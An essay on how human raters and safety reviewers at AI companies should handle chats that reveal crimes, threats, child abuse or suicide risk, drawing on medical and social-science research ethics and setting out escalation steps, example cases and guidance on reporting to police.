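Medical researchers who reanalyse samples collected by others have a similar problem, because they never meet the people the samples came from. Richardson and Cho (2012) argue that a chain of responsibilities can still connect them to those people. Wolf and colleagues suggest that such researchers work through whoever can identify the participant, and that they can reasonably do this only for findings with a strong benefit. They also say that nobody should anonymise data just to avoid telling people what it shows. An AI company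 that hides usernames from raters should therefore keep a way for its safety staff to trace a conversation back to an account.

One objection is that users haven't entrusted anything to the company if they don't know people read their chats. According to a review of *Moral Entanglements* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Richardson links the researcher's duties to the participant's decision to give up some privacy, and many users never knowingly made that decision. Even careful explanations don't always work. UK Biobank explained its policy in writing, but 158 of the 607 people who answered a questionnaire about it wrongly thought they could choose whether to hear about a serious finding. Still, it would be odd if a company owed people less because it had failed to tell them it was reading their messages.

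A more serious limitation is that entrustment creates duties to the user, not to the person the user threatens. If a user writes that he burned down a warehouse and that "Keller's house is next", the theory gives the company a reason to protect the user's secrets but not to protect Keller. Richardson accepts that everyone also has a general duty to rescue people in urgent need, and that duty is the better basis for warning the police.

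Escalating the message about Keller is close to an easy rescue, because it takes a few minutes and harms nobody if an expert then dismisses it. Calling the police is not an easy rescue, because a harmless user could end up in jail. In the standard examples of easy rescue, such as the man in the puddle, no third person gets hurt if the rescuer has misread the situation.

### When the finding goes to the police

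The student with the lump can decide whether to see a doctor, ask for a second opinion or do nothing. A user whom the company reports has no such choice. The information goes to the police, who act for the public and not for the user. He may learn about the report only when officers arrive.

Several of medicine's rules therefore don't work for a dangerous user. The company can't ask him whether he wants the police to know, and telling him first could lead him to destroy evidence or attack sooner. Hardly anyone thinks he should have a right to opt out. A patient can refuse a risky test, such as a biopsy, that doctors often need to find out whether a lump is cancer, but a suspect often can't refuse the search or questioning that police may need to find out whether a threat is real.

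The comparison with medicine works much better when the user is a victim. The woman whose partner choked her has the most to gain from the information, and she knows things a reviewer doesn't, such as what her partner might do if officers came to the door. Offering her help and letting her decide respects her control in the way Wolf and colleagues intended. Reporting her partner without asking her would take that control away. That may be justified if her life is in immediate danger or a child is involved, but not routinely.

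### Researchers who learn about crimes

Social scientists have faced problems much closer to a chat reviewer's. An interviewer who studies parenting may hear a father describe beating his son. Some interviewers are mandated reporters, and researchers commonly say in the consent form that they will report suspected child abuse. The father then knows before he speaks that he could be reported. But some parents will hide the abuse as a result, so researchers learn less and the child may get no help.

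American law protects some researchers from having to reveal what they learn. In 1972 a woman who had witnessed a killing in New York told the police she had seen the gunman in the waiting room of her methadone clinic. The clinic's director, Robert Newman, refused to hand over photographs of his patients. He had a federal promise of confidentiality under a 1970 law on drug research, and New York's highest court upheld his refusal.

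The modern version is the certificate of confidentiality. Since 2017 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, has issued one automatically for studies it funds that collect sensitive information about identifiable people. A certificate stops courts from demanding the information, but it also generally bars researchers from telling the police anything that identifies a participant unless the participant has consented or another law requires the disclosure. State laws on reporting child abuse therefore still apply. A researcher who wants to be free to warn someone about a planned attack should say so in the consent form, because in some states no law will require the warning.

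In studies funded by the US Justice Department, federal law protects what participants reveal about crimes they have already committed, but not about future crimes. Criminologists need people to be honest about their pasts, and would learn little about burglary if the burglars they interviewed were arrested as a result. British prison researchers likewise warn prisoners before an interview that they will have to pass on some disclosures, such as a plan to hurt someone.

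AI companies have no certificates, so they shouldn't promise more secrecy than the law gives them. In a Boston College oral history project, former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland described their part in the conflict after interviewers told them the recordings would stay secret until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors demanded recordings on behalf of the British authorities, and the courts made the college hand some of them over. Prosecutors later used recordings in a case against Ivor Bell over a 1972 murder, but in 2019 the judge ruled them unreliable and the jury cleared him. Even a detailed confession can be weak evidence when it is made to someone who isn't investigating a crime.

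Researchers who study suicide risk in online data have to decide whether to intervene at all. Those who analyse old, anonymous posts usually can't identify the writers, and the emergency may be long past, but those who follow people through their phones may learn of a crisis within minutes. In 2021 a panel of 24 experts led by the psychologist Matthew Nock agreed on safety practices for this kind of monitoring, including how to respond to different levels of risk.

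An alert meant to help someone can harm them if it goes to the wrong person. In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched an app called Radar, which scanned tweets for signs of distress and emailed people when someone they followed seemed suicidal. The recipients had signed up, but the charity hadn't asked the people whose tweets it scanned. Critics pointed out that a stalker could use the alerts to learn when a victim was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app after little more than a week.

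### Which rules carry over?

Most of medicine's rules about preparation also apply to AI companies, but the rules about the participant's choice may or may not apply, depending on whether the user is the person in danger.

| Medicine's rule | The user is a victim or suicidal | The user may harm someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for likely findings and tell people beforehand | Applies | Applies |
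| Ask an expert before acting | Applies, unless the delay could cost a life | Applies, unless the delay could cost a life |
| Weigh how serious the finding is and whether anyone can help | Applies | Applies, but the danger to other people counts too |
| Don't make everyone search | Applies to raters, not to safety reviewers | Applies to raters, not to safety reviewers |
| Tell the person directly | Applies, if a message wouldn't alert an abuser | Fails |
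| Let the person decline | Usually applies, but not if a life is in immediate danger or a child is at risk | Fails |

The rule about findings of unknown importance needs the most care. The psychologist should say nothing about an oddly sized amygdala, because telling the student would only cause worry. A rater who reads "They'll stop laughing soon" also doesn't know what it means, but should pass it to a safety reviewer. The student may develop symptoms and see a doctor, whereas the people the user is angry with may get no warning. Passing the message on also doesn't burden the user.

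## What should a reviewer do, step by step?

A reviewer who finds evidence of a crime should tell the company's safety staff quickly and do very little else. Searching for more evidence, saving a copy or asking the user what they meant could break the law, spoil the evidence or warn a suspect.

The table below marks each step as a legal requirement, an established practice or a recommendation. An established practice is one that a large AI company has described publicly or that appears in professional guidance, such as *Law Enforcement Referral* from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA).

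| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop the task. Don't submit it or skip it. | Recommendation |
| 2. Don't copy, photograph or forward anything. | Legal requirement for sexual images of children. For other material, established practice under companies' confidentiality rules. |
| 3. Don't investigate beyond your assigned work, and don't contact the user. | Recommendation. Entering a part of the system that is off limits can also be a crime. |
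| 4. If someone's life may be in danger, use the urgent route and make sure a person answers. | Established practice. In some places, such as Germany, a reviewer may also have a personal duty to make sure a warning gets through. |
| 5. Record what you saw and when. | Recommendation |
| 6. Leave the decision about the police to trained staff. | Established practice |
| 7. Ask what happened. | Recommendation |

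If a reviewer skips a task, the software may pass it to another reviewer, who then has to look at the same illegal picture or assess the same threat. The first reviewer should leave the task where it is until someone takes it over.

Safety reviewers may read a user's earlier conversations if that is part of their job. But they can't question suspects or witnesses, as TSPA notes, and asking a dangerous user "Did you mean that?" would mostly alert them that somebody is watching.

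A case is urgent if someone could die or be badly hurt before anyone reads the ordinary queue. If the reviewer isn't sure, they should treat it as urgent. An email to a shared inbox isn't enough, because the reviewer can't tell whether anyone has opened it. When minutes matter, the reviewer should phone first and write the note afterwards.

Suppose a rater in Nairobi opens the message from the first section about a man with a gun. Her note could read:

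> I opened task 48213 at 09:42 Nairobi time (06:42 UTC). The user writes, "He finishes his shift at six and I'll be waiting by his car with the gun." I can't see the user's name, the location or the date of the message. I read everything on the screen and opened no attachments. I phoned the urgent line at 09:44.

The time zone matters because the rater doesn't know where the user is. At 06:42 UTC in December, it is 17:42 in Sydney, 18 minutes before six.

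The rater should write the note in the company's system, not on her phone. She can keep her own record of the task number, the time and the name of the person she told, as long as it contains nothing about the user. This record would help her if anyone later asked whether she had reported the message.

### When the reviewer can't see the account

A rater with one anonymous conversation only has to decide whether someone with more information should look at it, not whether a threat is real. She should expect safety staff to dismiss most of what she sends them, as radiologists dismissed most of the scans that UK Biobank's radiographers flagged.

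The conversation may be weeks old by the time the reviewer reads it. She should still escalate it, because some attackers plan for months and only the safety staff can check the date. If the user has typed a name or address, she should say so in her note but not look the person up.

If the AI company has given raters a direct contact, the rater should use it first. She should then tell her team leader at the outsourcing firm or platform that she has reported something, without repeating what the user said. If the team leader is her only contact, she should ask them to forward the task number to the AI company immediately and to confirm when they have.

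### Findings and responses

The urgency ratings below are recommendations. "Minutes" means someone answers within 15 minutes and decides within an hour. "Days" means someone decides within a week.

| Finding | Urgency | Who decides | Likely recipient | What to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a child | Same day, or minutes if abuse may be continuing | Child-safety specialists | NCMEC, plus the police if a child is in immediate danger | The original file where it is, the user's prompts, upload time and account details |
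| Threat that someone could carry out soon | Minutes | On-call investigator | Police near the target or the user | The threat, anything that identifies the target or a weapon, and account details |
| Attack planning with no date | Same day | Investigators and a threat-assessment expert | Police near the target, and a national agency such as the FBI | All the relevant messages in order, with dates |
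| Child describing abuse at home | Minutes if the child is injured or afraid of what will happen next, otherwise same day | Child-safety specialists | Police or the local child-protection agency | The child's own words, and clues to age and location |
| Adult describing abuse by a partner | Minutes if her life is in danger, otherwise same day | Safety staff, guided by what she wants | Usually nobody without her consent, but the chatbot should offer her support services | Her account, in case she asks for it later |
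| User at risk of suicide | Minutes | Staff trained in crisis response | Crisis service, trusted contact or emergency services, as the company's policy allows | The messages that show the danger |
| Confession to an old, serious crime | Days, unless someone is still in danger | Legal team | Police where the crime happened, if the law allows | The exact words, and any names, dates and places |
| Violence that may be fiction | Same day | Safety reviewer | Usually nobody | The surrounding draft and the reason for the decision |
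| Minor past offence, such as buying cannabis | None | Nobody needs to | Nobody | Nothing extra |

American law requires the report to NCMEC, and the EU's Digital Services Act may require reports of threats to life. In most other cases the company can choose whether to report.

### A sexual image of a child in a rating batch

A rater is comparing two edited versions of a photograph when she realises that the original shows a child in a sexual act. She should stop looking and send the task number with a short description: "The uploaded picture seems to show a child in a sexual act. I opened it once, at 11:20." She doesn't need to work out the child's age or whether AI made the picture, and she shouldn't reopen it to check.

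A child-safety specialist then confirms what the picture shows, and the company reports it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that only trained experts on the responsible teams can see this material, and that they review it only when a classifier has flagged it. A rater may find a picture that the classifier missed, so a company that works this way also needs to let raters send cases to those experts. Engineers should remove the picture from every other rater's queue and from any data the company plans to use for training.

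Suppose the user also wrote, "She's asleep down the hall." NCMEC's *Guidelines on Identifiers of Online Enticement and Child Sex Trafficking* (2024) ask companies to give details when an offender lives near the child, has access to children as a parent or teacher, or may have made a new image. They also encourage companies to use the form's escalation field if a child faces imminent harm. A report that doesn't mention the danger might not stand out, since NCMEC flagged about 53,000 reports as urgent in 2025, or roughly one in 400. The company should also phone the police.

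If the rater hears nothing by the next day, she can report the picture to NCMEC herself, without attaching it. NCMEC's *The CyberTipline* gives a phone number as well as a website. In Britain, CEOP Education's *What to do if you come across child sexual abuse material* directs people to the Internet Watch Foundation and warns them not to share the material.

### Detailed attack planning with no date

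Over nine days, a user asks when a particular shopping centre is busiest and how many guards it has. Then he writes, "I've got my uncle's rifle now. People will finally know who I am." He doesn't say when he will do anything.

The safety reviewer should treat this as a danger to life and escalate it the same day. TSPA lists five things to consider before a referral: how credible the threat is, how imminent it is, how specific it is, whether anyone can act on it, and its potential for public attention. This threat is specific about the place and the weapon, and credible enough to take seriously, although he may be lying about the rifle. The police can act on it if the company has his email and IP addresses. Nobody knows how imminent the threat is, but the reviewer should hurry because he could attack tomorrow.

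Public attention should not affect the decision to report. If it did, a company might report a threat to a shopping centre but not an equally believable threat to one woman nobody has heard of. The public relations department would also have a reason to take part in the decision.

The company should refer this user to the police. The referral should quote the main messages and state that there is no date and that nobody has verified the rifle. Because a ban would alert him, the company should ask the police whether closing the account immediately would put anyone at risk. TSPA says that when a referral is called for, a ban should supplement it, not replace it.

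If the investigators decide against a referral, they should set a date to look at the case again and record what would change their minds. Otherwise the next reviewer who sees a message from the same user may not know that anyone was worried.

### A confession to an old killing

An earlier section described a user who wrote, "In 2016 I held my business partner under the water and told everyone he'd slipped." A rater who reads this should escalate it the same day, but doesn't need to use the urgent line unless the user seems to threaten someone else.

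An investigator should then check whether the user is writing fiction, whether anyone is still in danger, and whether news reports describe a death like this one. If such a report exists, the investigator should find out whether someone else is in prison for the death. Having an innocent person in prison is a strong moral reason to act quickly, although imprisonment alone probably doesn't meet the American test for an emergency disclosure.

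The company's lawyers then decide whether the law lets the company disclose the confession voluntarily. If it does, and the details match a real death, the company should tell the police force that investigated it. The victim's family may have believed for a decade that he slipped. The case for reporting is weaker if the confession is vague and matches no known death, because people invent crimes and the police could do little without a victim, date or place.

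If the law allows, the lawyers should preserve the relevant messages as soon as the case reaches them, because the user could delete the conversation while the lawyers are still discussing the case.

### A child who says a parent hurts them

A user writes, "I'm 11. Dad used the belt again and now my arm won't go straight. Please don't tell him." This is urgent because the child may have a broken arm and lives with the person who did it. The reviewer doesn't need proof that the user is a child or that the story is true, because the police or child-protection workers can check both.

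OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build products with its models, advises them to contact the emergency services if a child faces imminent harm, and to tell the child how to do the same. NCMEC probably isn't the right recipient, because the child hasn't described anything sexual. A reviewer in a state where every adult must report suspected abuse may also have to report it personally.

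An alert like the ones OpenAI sends to parents with linked accounts could lead this father to beat the child again. Safety staff therefore need to be able to stop alerts to parents, and they shouldn't email the account's address, which might be the father's.

ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, so someone at the company may also want to close an 11-year-old's account. They should wait until help has reached the child, because closing it sooner could cut the child off from the only place where they have asked for help.

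The company must still act even though the child wrote "Please don't tell him." But it can tell the police that the child is afraid of the father finding out, so that officers don't start by reading him the message when they arrive.

### A violent scene that may be a novel

Software flags a conversation in which a man waits outside his old headmaster's house with a hammer. The user wrote the scene in the first person and wants it "more frightening". A rater who sees only this could reasonably send it through the ordinary route.

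The safety reviewer, who can see more, finds that the headmaster is a real person in the user's home town, which is worrying. But the reviewer also finds 40,000 words of manuscript, a long argument about adverbs, and a question about whether the user should change the headmaster's name to avoid a libel suit. The libel question suggests that the user wants to publish the book and is unlikely to be planning a murder.

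The reviewer should dismiss the flag and record the reason, because software will probably flag the next chapter too. Someone should still look again if the user stops asking about the prose and starts asking when the real headmaster gets home.

TSPA says that threats worth reporting to the police generally exclude comedy, satire and "ambiguous speech". That is a reasonable standard for calling the police, but it would be a bad one for internal escalation, because ambiguous messages are the kind a rater should pass on.

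A request can break the rules even if it's for fiction. OpenAI bans users who try to get ChatGPT to write stories that put children in sexual situations, and reports them to NCMEC if apparent CSAM is involved.

### What the employer has to provide

A reviewer can follow this procedure only if the company has set up a channel for reports. In *Addressing AI generated child sexual exploitation and abuse*, the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, asks companies whether they have "clear escalation pathways for harmful outputs" and says many are still developing such practices. Companies also need escalation pathways for harmful things that users write. The steps below are recommendations except where noted.

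Thomson Reuters' *AI protecting human rights* distinguishes employees, outsourced staff and gig workers. These groups may not share an email system or a manager, but people rating the same model usually work in the same software, so a report button there would reach all of them. The button should send the task number automatically, hide the task from other raters, and ask whether someone could be hurt soon. If the rater answers yes, the software should alert a person on duty, at any hour. Raters also need a phone number, because a freelancer whose project has ended may no longer be able to open the software.

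**Written criteria.** TSPA wants companies to use an objective process to decide what counts as a threat, not "group think, experience, or intuition". OpenAI tells developers to write down who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent ones and who can make decisions. Raters need a shorter version of the written criteria, perhaps one page, with examples in the languages they work in.

If a trained reviewer recommends calling the police, a manager shouldn't be able to reject the recommendation alone. A second person trained in threat assessment should read the conversation before hearing the manager's view. *Enhancing School Safety Using a Threat Assessment Model* (2018), a US Secret Service guide for schools, gives similar advice. It recommends a team drawn from several disciplines and a low threshold for looking into a concern. The company can tell public relations staff about a case, but they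 shouldn't take part in the decision.

Each case should have a deadline. If it passes without a decision, the case should move automatically to a named senior person. The on-call investigator should be able to report an immediate danger to life without waiting for a manager or a lawyer. TSPA notes that a company's lawyers can approve referrals case by case or through a standing approval. Emergencies outside working hours require a standing approval, because a lawyer may not be available to review the case.

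The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a "differing professional opinion", which an independent panel then reviews. An AI company could do this on a smaller scale. A reviewer who disagreed with a manager's decision would write a few sentences explaining why, the manager would have to answer in writing, and both statements would stay with the case. Company lawyers may dislike this, because a victim's lawyers could find the record later. But a manager who has to sign a written answer will probably think harder about the decision.

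**Police contacts.** Companies that make many referrals commonly establish police contacts in advance, which saves time in a crisis. In the United States, thousands of local centres answer 911 calls. A worker in California who dials 911 about a user in Ohio may reach the wrong one, and TSPA warns that passing a report between centres can be very slow. For threats of violence, TSPA recommends the FBI's National Threat Operations Center. However, that centre, under an earlier name, took a call about the Parkland gunman that never reached the FBI's Miami office, so a company that knows where the danger is should also call the local police.

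In some countries, reporting a user to the local police could endanger them, for example because suicide attempts are a crime or the police retaliate against critics. TSPA suggests going through a large agency such as the FBI instead. This helps only if the agency doesn't pass the user's name to the local police, so the company should explain the danger in its report.

**Notice to users.** As well as warning users in advance, a company needs to plan whether and when to tell a user that it has given their data to the police, as TSPA points out. A sensible default would be to tell them once doing so wouldn't endanger anyone or interfere with an investigation. An innocent user could then correct a mistake or appeal a ban.

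**Aftercare.** Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who labels images for AI training, told the news agency AFP that workers spent whole days looking at dead bodies and that "Mental health support was not provided" (Rojas (2025), in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*). Meta, by contrast, says it requires its contractors to offer round-the-clock, on-site support, and the platform Remotasks says it has an anonymous hotline, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third party cos for multinational tech firms*. On-site support doesn't help freelancers who work at home. Companies should also pay raters for the time they spend reporting something and recovering from it, because raters paid by the task otherwise lose money when they stop to write a careful note.

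### When managers refuse to act

Suppose managers decide not to report the shopping-centre user because he hasn't named a date. The safety reviewer who escalated the case still thinks he will kill people. TSPA tells staff who have questions about the law to ask a supervisor or legal counsel, but her supervisor has already said no to reporting him.

The best argument for the reviewer going to the police herself is that nobody else may be able to, because the user made his plan in a private conversation. A confidential call is also much less drastic than telling the public, since officers can check what she says and decide to do nothing. Her managers may be worrying about publicity or lawsuits as well as the shopping centre.

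The best argument against a reviewer calling the police on her own is that she may be wrong, and that letting each reviewer decide alone would produce many more mistakes. Suppose 12 people read a harmless user's messages, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to call the police. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them will call is about 46%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most alarmed person decides for everyone. Colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but she should still take their disagreement seriously.

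How seriously the reviewer should take her managers' disagreement depends on their reasons. If they have read the messages and think the user is writing a thriller, they are disputing the evidence, and they may have noticed something she missed. If they accept that he might attack but say the danger isn't "imminent", or that a report would look bad, they haven't given her any reason to think people are safe, so she has much less reason to defer to them.

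There are other risks. Users may stop trusting a company's published rules if any employee can ignore them. The company may respond by letting reviewers see less, which would make real threats harder to recognise. The reviewer could lose her job. And an innocent user could find armed officers at his door because she wouldn't accept a reasonable decision.

In 1981, writing about the Ford Pinto's unsafe fuel tank, the philosopher Richard De George proposed a test for when engineers should go public about a dangerous product. He thought an engineer may do so if the product threatens serious harm, she has told a superior, and the company's internal channels have failed. She has a duty to do so only if she also has documented evidence that would convince an impartial person and good reason to believe that going public will prevent the harm. Those conditions are too strict for a call to the police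 about an attack that could happen tomorrow. Working through every internal channel could take weeks, and a reviewer shouldn't take documents home to prove her case. But De George was right that she should normally try the company first, and that her duty is stronger if her report is likely to prevent the harm.

She should therefore go outside only if she honestly believes that someone faces a real risk of death or serious injury, and her managers haven't given a convincing reason to think otherwise. An old theft or a tax fraud doesn't justify it. These steps are recommendations, unless the law where she lives gives her a personal duty to report:

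1. **Ask why.** The managers may know that the police already have the information, or that the user is in custody. She should ask for the reason in writing and point out any message they may have overlooked.
2. **Use a second internal channel.** This could be the legal department, a compliance officer or a board committee on safety. She should record her disagreement and say when she needs an answer. For an undated attack, that might be the end of the day.
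3. **Get legal advice.** The company's lawyers represent the company, so she needs her own. She should ask whether she has to report, what she may disclose and what protection she has. She shouldn't send the lawyer the user's messages unless the lawyer confirms that she may.
4. **Tell the police only what they need.** She should describe what she read, say what she doesn't know, and take no files. She shouldn't contact a journalist, post about the user or try to find him.
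5. **Tell the company's legal team that she has called**, unless her own lawyer advises against it. The company can then preserve the messages and prepare for a request from the police.

If the user writes that he is in the car park with the rifle, the reviewer should call the police immediately and try the second channel while she waits for them to answer.

A rater can follow the same order, but she can't tell the police who the user is. She should give them the AI company's name and the task number, and explain that the company can trace the account. The police can then send the company an emergency request, which could lead them to the user within hours. OpenAI, for example, accepts legal requests from government agencies through an online portal. If the rater says only that "someone on the internet is going to shoot people," officers will have almost nothing to work with.
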